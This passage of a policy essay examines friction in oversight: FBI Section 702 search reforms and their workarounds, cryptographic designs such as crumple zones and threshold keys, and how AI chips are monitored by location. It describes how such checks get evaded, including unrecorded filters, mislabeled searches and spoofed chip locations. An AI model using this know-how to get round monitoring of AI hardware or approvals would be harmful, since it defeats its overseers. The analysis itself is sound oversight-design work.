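| 2020 | 852,894 | | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% | Data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches; free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Deputy director approves the most sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Penalties; reasons typed before the search; lawyers approve all batches |
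| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Lawyers approve every search about an American; Justice Department checks them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | |

The fall of 96% in 2022 is misleading because 2021 was an unusual year. CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops* reports that 1.9 million searches in the first half of 2021 related to a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. That number comes from an older counting method that included repeated searches, so it can't be subtracted from the total in the table. Measuring from 2020 instead still gives a fall of 86%.

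The totals include each search term only once a year, however often staff use it, so they do not give the exact number of searches. They also do not give the number of people, because one American may account for several terms, such as a name and two email addresses. Batches can inflate the totals further. If a batch contains 50 terms and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans. When staff run fewer batches, the total can therefore fall by much more than the number of Americans searched for.

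### Why no single change gets the credit

Excluding the data by default best explains the first big fall in searches. The court compared the three months after the change with an earlier three-month period in 2021, found a "precipitous decline" and said the new default was the only apparent explanation. Much of the decline probably came from staff no longer searching intercepted messages by accident, rather than from deterrence. GEDmatch's users similarly dropped out of police searches when its default changed.

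But lawyers began approving large batches in the same month that the FBI changed the first of its two systems, and the text box followed within months. The effects of the 2024 changes are even harder to separate. Approval by lawyers, full checks and the ban on most crime-only searches all came from one Act, ten months after the FBI had introduced penalties. The year in the table also began more than four months before the Act passed, so some of the decline may have come before it. The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform, which was sensible because the FBI had introduced them too close together.

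The FBI could have learned more by introducing the changes in some field offices before others. One mid-sized office went further than the rest by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners. It reported no unreasonable burden, but the Inspector General does not compare its search numbers with those of similar offices.

The rise in 2025 has several possible explanations too. The 2024 Act still allowed searches for evidence that prosecutors might have to give to defendants, and these rose from 113 to 1,081. Those figures include repeated terms, so they don't show exactly how much of the overall increase came from these searches. Staff may also have become more comfortable with the new procedure.

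The additional searches seem to have found very little. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* cites an FBI letter saying that 38% of searches returned results in 2024 and 28% in 2025. That is about 2,100 searches with results in each year. ODNI points out that an empty result can still be useful because it may clear someone who resembles a suspect.

### What happened to batches

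The table gives the number of approved batch jobs in each quarter.

| | March–May | June–August | September–November | December–February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 51 | 49 | 53 | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 33 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 2025 | 5 | | | |

Before September 2023, smaller batches needed no approval, so the early figures may omit some of them. FBI staff told the Inspector General that the approval requirement explained at least part of the decline. When one form covers many searches, the person who compiled the list can readily justify them all in one sentence. Requiring approval fixes this weakness because a lawyer can refuse the list.

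The timing suggests other causes also mattered. The number of batches had dropped to 11 by the summer of 2023, before lawyers had to approve the small ones. In the same month that this rule began, the FBI removed intercepted messages from the system where staff had run many of the improper batches. Staff may have stopped running batches partly because they had lost a convenient tool.

The quality of the remaining batches improved greatly. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches between 2019 and 2021. After lawyers began approving every batch, reviewers found only two batches that failed to meet the legal standard. A few batch jobs can still contain many searches, however. ODNI counted 3,486 approved batch searches in the year to November 2025, though the FBI ran only 15 batch jobs in the first half of that year.

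### Whether the remaining searches followed the rules

The FBI's internal auditors and the National Security Division have each checked samples of searches against the legal standard. The auditors looked at searches of Section 702 data together with other foreign intelligence data. The Division's figures cover the Section 702 searches it reviewed.

| Who checked | Searches made in | Met the standard |
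|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors (2,159 searches) | April 2020 – March 2021 | 82% |
| FBI auditors (558 searches) | July 2021 – March 2022 | 96% |
| National Security Division | 2021 | about 91% |
| National Security Division | 2022 | about 97% |
| National Security Division (9,089 searches about Americans) | April 2024 – April 2025 | 99.3% |

The FBI's second audit was meant to test the 2021 changes, and the fall in failures from 18% to 4% is encouraging. But the audit measured the combined effect of the new default, batch approval and training. Justice Department lawyers also said the auditors had become better at applying the standard between the two audits, which may explain some of the drop.

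In the last row, 68 searches failed the standard. In 37 of these, the user mistyped the search term, and in 13 the user left out a limit on the search, usually one that a lawyer had approved. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Another 49 searches met the standard but went ahead without a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule. If these procedural errors also count as failures, the compliance rate is 98.6%.

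This is much better than searching for 19,000 campaign donors. A lawyer's approval cannot prevent a typing error made afterwards, so many of the remaining errors need a software fix. An approval form built into the search system could copy the approved term and its limits directly into the search. Staff suggested this, but the FBI's main system is too old to support it.

The most sensitive searches depend on the judgment of one person, the FBI's deputy director. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told investigators that he examined each request in detail and refused several, either because of how the search would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Some requests waited weeks or months. The FBI keeps no record of refusals, and it rejected the Inspector General's recommendation to start keeping one, arguing that this would take resources without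 protecting anyone's privacy.

That is a bad decision, because outsiders now can't tell how much the approval requirement restrains FBI staff. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. FBI staff may have asked for more of them, or approval may have become easier to get. A simple list of requests and decisions would help to explain the increase.

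### Reading the results without giving a reason

Between 2021 and September 2023, the software prompted staff for a written reason after they ran a search but before it showed them the messages. National Security Division reviewers found several cases in which staff had used workarounds to read the messages without entering a reason. The FBI stopped this by moving the prompt before the search. Designers should put friction before the system retrieves the data, because afterwards every route to the results needs its own barrier.

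One employee avoided giving a reason more simply, by labeling an American as a foreigner. The FBI classified this as negligence, although the employee did it to see the results. In Senate testimony, Klein (2026) said there had never been a documented case of intentional abuse of Section 702. Such statements depend partly on how the FBI classifies cases like this one.

Whether a search needs approval still depends on how the user labels it. In field-office reviews after the 2024 Act, the National Security Division examined 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as being about foreigners and found that 64 were about Americans. No lawyer had approved 57 of those. One person working from outdated guidance accounted for many of the wrong labels, so most were probably accidental. But a system that relies on users to say whether a search needs approval should include regular checks of the searches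 they said didn't need it.

### The participants filter

The second workaround was part of the FBI's main search system. A user looking at a foreign target's messages could open a list of the people who had been in contact with that target, select one and read that person's messages. If the person was American, this did much the same thing as a search for their name. But the software treated it as a filter, so the user did not have to give a reason or get a lawyer's approval, and the system kept no record.

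Justice Department lawyers, who cannot use the system, learned of this "participants filter" around August 2024. They told the court and eventually concluded that using the filter was legally a search. The FBI switched it off in early 2025. It came back later that year with the usual prompts and records, so part of the rise in the 2025 count may be searches that previously went uncounted.

The lawyers thought that most of these searches had probably met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that was already supposed to meet it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, also describes the filter as a way to narrow a search. This is a reasonable argument that the filter did limited harm, but nobody could check whether the searches had met the standard, because the system had kept no record. A lawyer's approval to look at a foreign target's messages also does not cover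 picking out an American's.

There is no evidence that staff used the filter to avoid the new forms, but it gave them an unrecorded way to get the data just as official searches became most laborious. Anyone adding friction to an oversight tool should first list every function that can return the same data, including sorting, filtering and exporting.

A second filter may have had the same problem. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, cites press reports that in March 2026 the court found the FBI using a similar tool without recording or auditing the searches. The Brennan Center says the CIA and the National Security Agency reportedly have such tools too. According to The American Prospect (2026), the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer them. The details remain uncertain because the opinion was classified and, as of 9 June, Senator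 Ron Wyden had been unable to get it released (Cato Institute, 2026).

### Missed threats and audit fatigue

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General that they worried about the searches staff no longer ran. If an agent decides not to search for a name, the FBI might miss a connection to a planned attack. The officials gave three reasons why staff might hold back:

- Writing a justification and filling in a long approval form takes time.
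- Every search about an American leads to later checks by two offices, and staff may have to answer questions about it weeks afterwards. Officials call the resulting reluctance "audit fatigue".
- Staff fear punishment for an honest mistake. Some call the penalties "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance act.

Agents fear punishment more than the record justifies. The FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it decided under its penalty rules up to November 2024. But agents may still have reason to worry, because decisions sometimes took months and the FBI could suspend their access in the meantime.

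All this could discourage useful searches, because the agent does the paperwork and risks the penalty, while the public benefits if the search reveals an attack. The agent also can't know in advance which searches will find something, and most find nothing.

The evidence that this happens is thin, however. Nobody had analysed why the searches declined, and none of the staff who ran searches told the Inspector General that they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard colleagues were. The Inspector General reported no specific threat that the FBI had missed because of such reluctance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff took the decline as a sign that the rules deter unnecessary searches, but shared the worry that they might also deter necessary ones. ODNI (2025) attributed the fall in 2024 partly to "individual caution", which could mean that staff were avoiding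 unnecessary searches or necessary ones.

Freddy Martinez, a researcher at a government watchdog group, drew a different conclusion from the earlier fall in searches. He told CyberScoop that if the FBI could do without 95% of its searches, there was reason to doubt official warnings that reforms would slow it down. Accidental searches and one huge investigation had inflated the earlier numbers, which weakens his argument. Still, the fall does show that the old volume of searches was a poor measure of what the FBI needed.

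Some of the burden could be removed without weakening the protection. The Inspector General found that the Justice Department's lawyers and the FBI's auditors largely duplicated each other's checks, and recommended that the lawyers keep reviewing every search about an American while the auditors focus on other things. Staff also wanted a safe way to practise searches, and the FBI planned a training tool, the Query Assistant, that would score a proposed search. Friction can reassure staff as well as deter them. In the office that required approval for everything, agents appreciated the "top cover" of a written reason and a lawyer's signature, which protected them if someone later questioned the search.

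### Whether only a warrant will do

Critics of the programme deny that the reforms have succeeded. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown because searches using the participants filter were not counted. The published totals could therefore be slightly low or far too low. The compliance rates also omit these searches, since reviewers could check only those that the system had recorded.

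The second argument in Just Security would apply even if the numbers were complete. The article argues that the Fourth Amendment requires an independent judge to decide whether the government may search for an American's messages, and that approval by the FBI's own lawyers is not a substitute. It cites a 2019 appeals court ruling that such a search is a separate event from the original collection, and a later ruling in the same case that the searches at issue were unconstitutional. Courts have generally accepted the collection itself, so the dispute is about the later searches.

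The government used to object that warrants would overwhelm the courts. The authors reply that this is much less persuasive now that the number of searches has fallen by 97.5%. That percentage compares an old count that included repeats with a new one that doesn't, but their point stands because the new count alone fell by 95% from 2022 to 2024. Most proposals would also let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, which the authors say would remove the need for 62% to 98% of warrant applications.

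They also argue that warrants would end audit fatigue. A judge would refuse an agent with a weak case, instead of the FBI penalizing the agent, and the FBI could drop many of its internal checks. Warrants could plausibly reduce the fear of punishment, but they are less likely to reduce the paperwork, because a court application would probably take longer than the FBI's form.

Defenders such as Klein answer that the 2024 reforms are working and that the programme is too valuable to put at risk. Warrants also suit some searches poorly. In 2025, according to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), 786 of the searches about Americans were about victims and 3,934 were about targets or subjects of investigations. The FBI could hardly show a judge that the victim of a foreign hacker was probably an enemy agent, so a warrant rule would need an exception for victims. The proposals include exceptions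 for security needs. In 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie.

A warrant requirement would add the independent second party that FBI searches lack. But it would not have stopped unapproved searches through the participants filter, because software that didn't require a lawyer's approval would not have required a judge's either. Just Security also wants Congress to make the agencies explain how they will keep other search tools from being used to bypass the rules. That would be necessary whether the approval comes from a lawyer or a court.

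## Building the cost into cryptography

FBI staff could use the participants filter without giving a reason because the messages were already readable and only the software's prompts restricted access. Cryptography can add friction to the data itself by locking each message with a puzzle that anyone must solve to read it, whichever search function they use.

Most designs of this kind come from a long dispute about whether police should be able to read encrypted messages and phones. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Cryptographers who tried to give police limited access had to keep police from using that access on everybody, and the designer of an oversight tool has much the same problem.

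### Depositing part of a key

In the 1990s the US government wanted key escrow, a system in which people would deposit copies of their encryption keys with trustees, who would release them for authorised wiretaps. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, objected that users' privacy would then depend entirely on the authorities following the rules. A less trustworthy government could later collect everyone's keys and scan all their email.

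The cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested depositing only part of each key. The standard cipher of the time used 56-bit keys. If the user deposits 8 bits, the government has to find the other 48 by trying up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need 39 hours on average. That is acceptable for one suspect, but a million keys would take the same computer about 4,500 years.

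Bellare and Goldwasser found several problems with this. The government can't check that a user has deposited the correct bits, and many kinds of key have a structure that may make the missing bits easier to find. In some versions, the government could also work out the missing parts before it obtained the deposited ones, which Bellare and Goldwasser call "early recovery". It could spend years doing this for the whole population, and then recover every key as soon as the trustees handed over their parts.

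Their solution was a "time capsule", a mathematical container that takes a set amount of computing to open. The user seals the key in a capsule and divides the capsule among several trustees. The trustees know nothing about the capsule until enough of them combine their pieces, so nobody can start opening it early. Each trustee can verify that the capsule contains the right key and takes the promised amount of computing to open. A thief who copied the trustees' records would get only sealed capsules, whereas the hackers who broke into American interception systems could copy information about wiretaps directly.

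With a time capsule, as with a GPS tracker, the authority pays once per person. After it recovers someone's key, it can read everything encrypted with that key at no further cost.

### A price for every message

In CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), the computer scientists Charles Wright and Mayank Varia explained their proposal to make outsiders do a separate computation for each message they decrypt. The design is named after the parts of a car that give way in a crash to protect the passengers. A messaging app generates an ordinary key, uses it to choose a second key from a much smaller set, and encrypts the message with the second key. The recipient shares the original key and can derive the second at once, but an outsider has to search the set.

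Wright and Varia made this search resemble Bitcoin mining, so they could estimate its cost from existing mining machines and electricity prices. Searching 2⁶⁰ keys would cost about $1,000, and searching 2⁷⁰ about $1 million.

A price of $1,000 would not deter a criminal from reading a message worth $10,000. Wright and Varia therefore added a much harder entry puzzle, which an outsider must solve before attempting any message. They estimated that it could cost between $150 million and $2 billion. Wright and Varia (2018), in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, give the total cost *C* of opening *n* messages as:

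*C* = *I* + *M* × *n*

Here *I* is the entry cost and *M* is the price per message. The entry cost keeps out ordinary criminals but does little to restrain an agency that has already paid it. That restraint comes from *M*. At $1,000 per message, opening 10,000 messages costs $10 million. An agency can't reduce the price by batching messages, whereas Flock's users could type one reason for a batch of searches.

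This price would also prevent many ordinary investigations. The Massachusetts wiretap that collected 315,815 messages would have cost $316 million, while the average American wiretap costs about $93,000. Varia responds that a designer can set separate prices for each region, app, person and message. A high price per person and a low one per message would work somewhat like a search warrant for a house, which takes effort to obtain but covers more than one room.

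Wright and Varia also applied the idea to phone records. In their example, each record costs $8 to open and each person makes 100 calls a month. Monitoring one suspect for a year would cost about $10,000, and monitoring all 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion. The phone company would keep an encrypted index so investigators could pay to find a suspect's records without opening everybody else's.

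Some legitimate searches need records about many people to find one. In 2010, while looking for a group that had robbed banks in three cities, the FBI compared lists of phones that had connected to nearby towers. It found a suspect's number on all three lists, but also obtained data on about 150,000 other people. At $8 per record, one record for each of them would have cost $1.2 million. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes a better solution for such cases. A cryptographic protocol compares the lists while they remain encrypted and gives the FBI only the numbers that appear on all of them, which leaves it incapable of reusing the rest.

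A price favors people with more money as well as those with more important reasons to read a message. Wright concedes that a dictator could spend whatever it took to read critics' messages, and that the design may not protect a candidate for high office, whose messages could be worth more than they cost to open. Someone without a warrant could also solve the puzzle.

### How the price falls and who resets it

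Computing gets cheaper, so the price of solving a given puzzle falls. If costs halve every two years, a puzzle that costs $1,000 to solve today will cost $1,000 × (½)⁵, or about $31, in ten years.

| Years after sending | One message | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | $500 | $5 million |
| 4 | $250 | $2.5 million |
| 10 | $31 | $312,500 |
| 20 | $0.98 | $9,766 |

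A designer can reset the price for new messages by enlarging the set of possible keys. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Adding one bit every two years would therefore keep the price at $1,000.

This doesn't protect old messages, because nobody can add bits to a copy the agency has already stored. For a message to still cost $1,000 to read after ten years, the designer would have to set the cost at $32,000 today. Varia recommends planning ahead like this. Wright sees an advantage in the falling cost, because police with an unsolved murder could wait until the evidence was affordable. But an agency that wanted to read 10,000 people's old messages could wait too. A time limit on storage is therefore a useful addition to a price.

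Somebody also has to be trusted to choose the number of bits. The agency is a poor choice because it benefits from a low price. Wright and Varia discuss letting the service provider decide, since it could resist mass surveillance while allowing legitimate investigations. But a provider could set a price so high that it amounted to a refusal, or give in to a government that threatened its business. Wright compares the price to a dial and thinks society should set it.

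The dial could also make a rollback of the safeguard easy to miss. Removing ten bits would reduce a price of $1,000 to about $1, and an official could describe the change as a technical adjustment. To guard against that, the legislature could fix the price in money and have an independent body publish the calculation that converts it into bits.

The entry puzzle also requires trust in whoever chooses its parameters. Varia told Route Fifty (*Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum*, 2018) that the puzzle might change every year or two, which would force agencies to pay the entry cost again. The original version depends on parameters such as large prime numbers. In *Crumpled and Abraded Encryption* (2019), Griffy warns that these could hide a backdoor, so whoever chose them might be able to skip the puzzle. Griffy's alternative uses hash functions, which turn any data into a short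 fingerprint and don't need such parameters.

### Unlocking a phone only after a delay

Hardware can also add friction. Stefan Savage's *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) proposes that a phone keep a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that the phone's software can write to but not read. Police could recover the passcode only if they seized the phone, held it for an extended period and got the manufacturer's authorisation for that device. The phone would then show a message at startup so that the owner would know about the access.

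The seizure and the delay protect against different abuses. Police who want to open 10,000 phones have to seize 10,000 phones, which rules out remote mass surveillance. The delay doesn't grow with the number of phones, because 500 phones can go through it at the same time. It mainly prevents secret access, since people notice if their phone is missing for days.

The manufacturer still has to guard the key that authorises access. Savage compares this to guarding the key that a company uses to sign software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green objects that companies may use update keys only about once a month, whereas police requests would arrive constantly. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn points out that more employees would then need access to the key. The Cato Institute adds that misuse of an update key is easier to detect than decryption of stolen data, because the attacker has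 to put malicious software on somebody's device. Savage would reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve each use of the key and keeping records that outsiders can audit.

Police may also have a cheaper workaround. Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018) mentions a commercial product that cost $30,000 and let police open as many phones as they had warrants for. Opening 1,000 phones with it would cost $30 per phone, with no built-in delay or notice to the owner.

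### Several keyholders and a public log

A designer can use mathematics to enforce Savage's requirement for several approvals. Suppose the secret number is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The designer takes a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each keyholder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require *k* keyholders, the designer uses a curve that *k* points determine. Real systems do this with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

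A threshold signature uses the same idea to approve a request. Each keyholder signs with their own share, and software combines *k* partial signatures into one that anybody can verify. The keyholders never need to put the complete signing key in one place.

Suppose a tool requires approval from three of five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request. If they decide independently, the request succeeds about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, a proper request also fails about 0.9% of the time, but it would fail 41% of the time if all five had to sign. The same choice of how many approvals to require arises for keyholders who can shut down an AI system.

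These figures depend on the keyholders being independent, so five officials with the same boss may offer little more protection than one. In one design that Monteiro surveys, police must also find randomly chosen members of the public and use their devices to complete the approval. Nobody knows in advance whom to pressure, though police could still coerce people once they are chosen.

A threshold signature can fail as a safeguard if one approval can cover a list of 10,000 targets, which brings back the batch problem. It can also fail if the agency controls the software that checks the signature, since it can then remove the check. Splitting the decryption key is safer, because the data stay unreadable until enough keyholders take part.

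Cryptography can also force an agency to leave a record. Before a search, the agency publishes a fingerprint of the warrant combined with a random number. This hides the suspect's name but commits the agency to the details, since a different warrant would produce a different fingerprint. Each log entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, and anyone who kept a copy of the log can detect the change.

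The log becomes a barrier if decryption depends on it. In a 2021 system called ARLEAS, police can decrypt a message only if they have a judge's authorisation and proof that the public ledger contains an entry about the interception. Under such a design, the participants filter could not have worked without a record.

A log does not show whether a warrant is genuine, and ARLEAS does not prevent abuse if the judge and the police collude. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) therefore adds a board that checks each entry against its warrant and has legal powers to stop abuse. Each entry can cover only one device, so the public can see how many devices police have targeted. Flock's logs were much harder to interpret, because one search appeared in the records of thousands of towns.

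### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that combined several of these ideas. It would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service. For each photo, an iPhone would compute a fingerprint designed to survive changes such as resizing, and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known images.

Each match would supply one share of a secret, and Apple could examine the matching images only once it had enough shares. A human reviewer would then check the images before Apple notified the authorities. After criticism, Apple said it expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which it described as containing "a drastic safety margin", according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*.

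The main objection was that a government could force Apple to add other images to the list. The blog Educated Guesswork cites two American digital rights groups that raised this concern, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The phone would compare fingerprints the same way whether they came from abuse images or political posters.

Apple responded by adding friction to changes in the list of image fingerprints. It would include a fingerprint only if at least two child safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had supplied it. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) quotes Apple's explanation that users would not have to trust any one government. Apple also planned to distribute the same software worldwide and publish a fingerprint of the whole list. In a passage that 9to5Mac reproduced,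 Apple argued that a government that got an image onto the list would still have to coerce Apple's reviewers into flagging it.

These were serious safeguards, and a single government would have had trouble getting around them quietly. But two governments could cooperate, and the published fingerprint would show only that everyone had the same list, not what was on it. Apple had also chosen the mathematically enforced threshold of 30, and it could change both that number and the two-jurisdiction rule.

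On 3 September 2021 Apple said it was reconsidering the timing and gave no release date, the Innocent Lives Foundation reported. It later abandoned the plan, so nobody learned whether the safeguards would have held. Apple eventually offered end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, which prevents Apple itself from reading it. British officials ordered the company to disable this protection, and Apple withdrew it in the UK while challenging the order, according to Monteiro. This shows that a government can make Apple change a security feature, though it doesn't prove that one would have widened Apple's list.

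### Whether built-in access is always a weakness

The best-known case against all such designs is by fifteen computer scientists and security experts. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, argue that built-in access makes everyone less secure for three reasons:

- Good messaging systems delete each key after use, so that a thief who steals a key can't read earlier messages. Keeping access for police would undo this.
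- Access features make software more complex, which creates flaws that are hard to find.
- Whoever holds the access keys becomes a target. Splitting the keys among several holders would help, but police want data too quickly for that to be practical.

They also ask what happens when other countries demand the same access. If a British company's app has users in China, for example, the company might have to give the Chinese police access.

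An attack on a proposal by Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, illustrates the problem of complexity. Like Savage's later design, Ozzie's required police to have the phone and the manufacturer to supply a key. The cryptographer Eran Tromer noticed that a criminal could steal a victim's phone and let police seize a decoy that displayed the stolen phone's code. Police would get the unlocking key from the manufacturer and enter it into the decoy, which would send it to the criminal. Savage suggested ways to prevent this but did not build them into a complete protocol.

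The designers answer some of these objections. Crumple zones have no master key to steal, and Varia says they are compatible with deleting keys after use. In Savage's design, a stolen authorisation key is useless without the phone. Wright argues that a limited form of access gives companies a fallback if a government would otherwise ban encryption or demand unlimited access. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, replies that Varia's call for more technical research does not address the underlying security risks. Savage presents his design as preliminary, and researchers on both sides agree that no current proposal is ready for billions of phones.

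Monteiro raises a different objection, which better engineering would not answer: even a secure system would impose a means of access on people whom nobody suspects of anything.

These objections apply most strongly to private messages, which outsiders otherwise can't read. An agency can already read everything in its own monitoring database, so adding a puzzle there reduces access. *ArchiveSafe* (Sabry, Samavi and Stebila, 2020) proposes this for archives. Everyone, including authorised users, has to solve a puzzle to open a file, so a thief who copies the whole archive has to solve one for each file. If a puzzle takes one minute, opening ten files takes ten minutes and opening a million takes almost two years on the same computer. A thief with 1,000 computers could open a million in about 17 hours, however, so the designer should calculate an attack's cost in money as well as the time it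 would take.

### When codebreaking removes the cost

All these designs depend on nobody finding a much faster way to solve the mathematics. Computer prices fall gradually enough to plan for, but a new method of attack can suddenly make the computation easy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

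A more serious warning came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing models it had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's newer post-quantum standards. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

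The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether any of the designs described here are affected. The entry puzzle in crumple zones looks more vulnerable than the puzzle for each message, because Wright and Varia based its difficulty on a known attack on public-key cryptography, and a better attack would make it easier to solve. With threshold signatures, someone who broke the signature scheme could forge an approval without involving any keyholder.

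A designer can prepare by making the algorithms easy to replace and by using more than one kind of friction. Varia suggests combining a computing cost with other barriers, such as keys held in escrow, so that an agency would still face the second barrier if the first failed. Replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that someone has already copied, so deleting old data remains important.

Secrecy is another problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, which is sensible while others repair their systems, and they consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. If a similar discovery made a crumple zone cheap to open, the government could learn of it before the public did, even though the price was meant to restrain that government's own agencies.

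## Friction in the monitoring of AI chips, training and use

Puzzles and split keys can protect only data that somebody has decided to collect. Governments have mostly not yet decided to collect data about AI, so a designer can still limit what a monitor records. The table lists types of information from least to most revealing.

| What the monitor records | A new use it would permit | Friction that fits |
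|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Mapping another country's data centres | Report only whether the chip is in an approved country |
| How much computing it does | Estimating the size of a competitor's next model | Report only whether a total has passed a fixed threshold |
| Who the customer is | Checking customers against police or immigration lists | Leave names with the cloud company until a second party approves their release |
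| What type of work it runs | Enforcing a chip maker's sales terms | Have a person check each alert before anyone looks further |
| What the training data or conversations contain | Finding trade secrets or political opinions | Let software answer one agreed question, and require a separate approval to read anything |

### Checking where a chip is

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by sending chips through other countries. This would be harder if chips could prove where they were. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how that could work over the internet:

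1. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its answer with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
4. Several servers combine their measurements to narrow down the chip's position.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go to the chip and back. A chip that takes *t* milliseconds to answer is therefore at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server. If it answers a server in Tokyo within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than light would. The owner could cheat by copying the chip's private key to a machine in an approved country, so the chip has to keep that key unreadable.

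More exact estimates of a chip's location are easier to fake. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so calculating a precise distance requires assuming a typical delay. An owner with a fast private line can respond sooner than that assumption predicts, which makes the chip look closer than it is. The cruder calculation is harder to fake and also reveals less, because it can rule out a country without identifying a building.

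Location checks work badly near borders, however. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre, that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius around central Singapore includes part of Malaysia.

Location checks are fairly cheap. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the feasibility of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware. For location checks, Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari considers software-based checks achievable in the near term but says that strongly tamper-resistant ones still need research.

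### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 the chip maker Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The aim is to combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a modest number, since O'Gara and colleagues note that a developer may use more than 100,000 chips to train one leading model. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

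The monitoring has already spread to more companies. Nvidia had earlier made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. No legislature had to approve either step, because Nvidia sets the terms for its own customers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board. The appointment makes someone responsible for the programme but gives nobody outside Nvidia a say in what the software collects.

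Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and server telemetry, the data that servers send about their own operation. Telemetry can show much more than location, such as how busy the chips are. A customer worried about mission creep could ask for a contract that lists every type of data the software sends. Nvidia also said it would implement the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely from another country, so enforcing those rules will probably require information about customers too.

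Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted an exported chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip. The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible.

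A House committee passed a version of the proposal in March 2026, and in mid-November legislators were still negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The proposal names a narrow purpose, which critics could compare with later uses. But it lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so the department could move from occasional inspections to continuous signals without asking Congress again.

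Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, worries that the checks will be too weak. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. If owners can predict when inspectors will come, they can move smuggled chips beforehand.

### Counting compute

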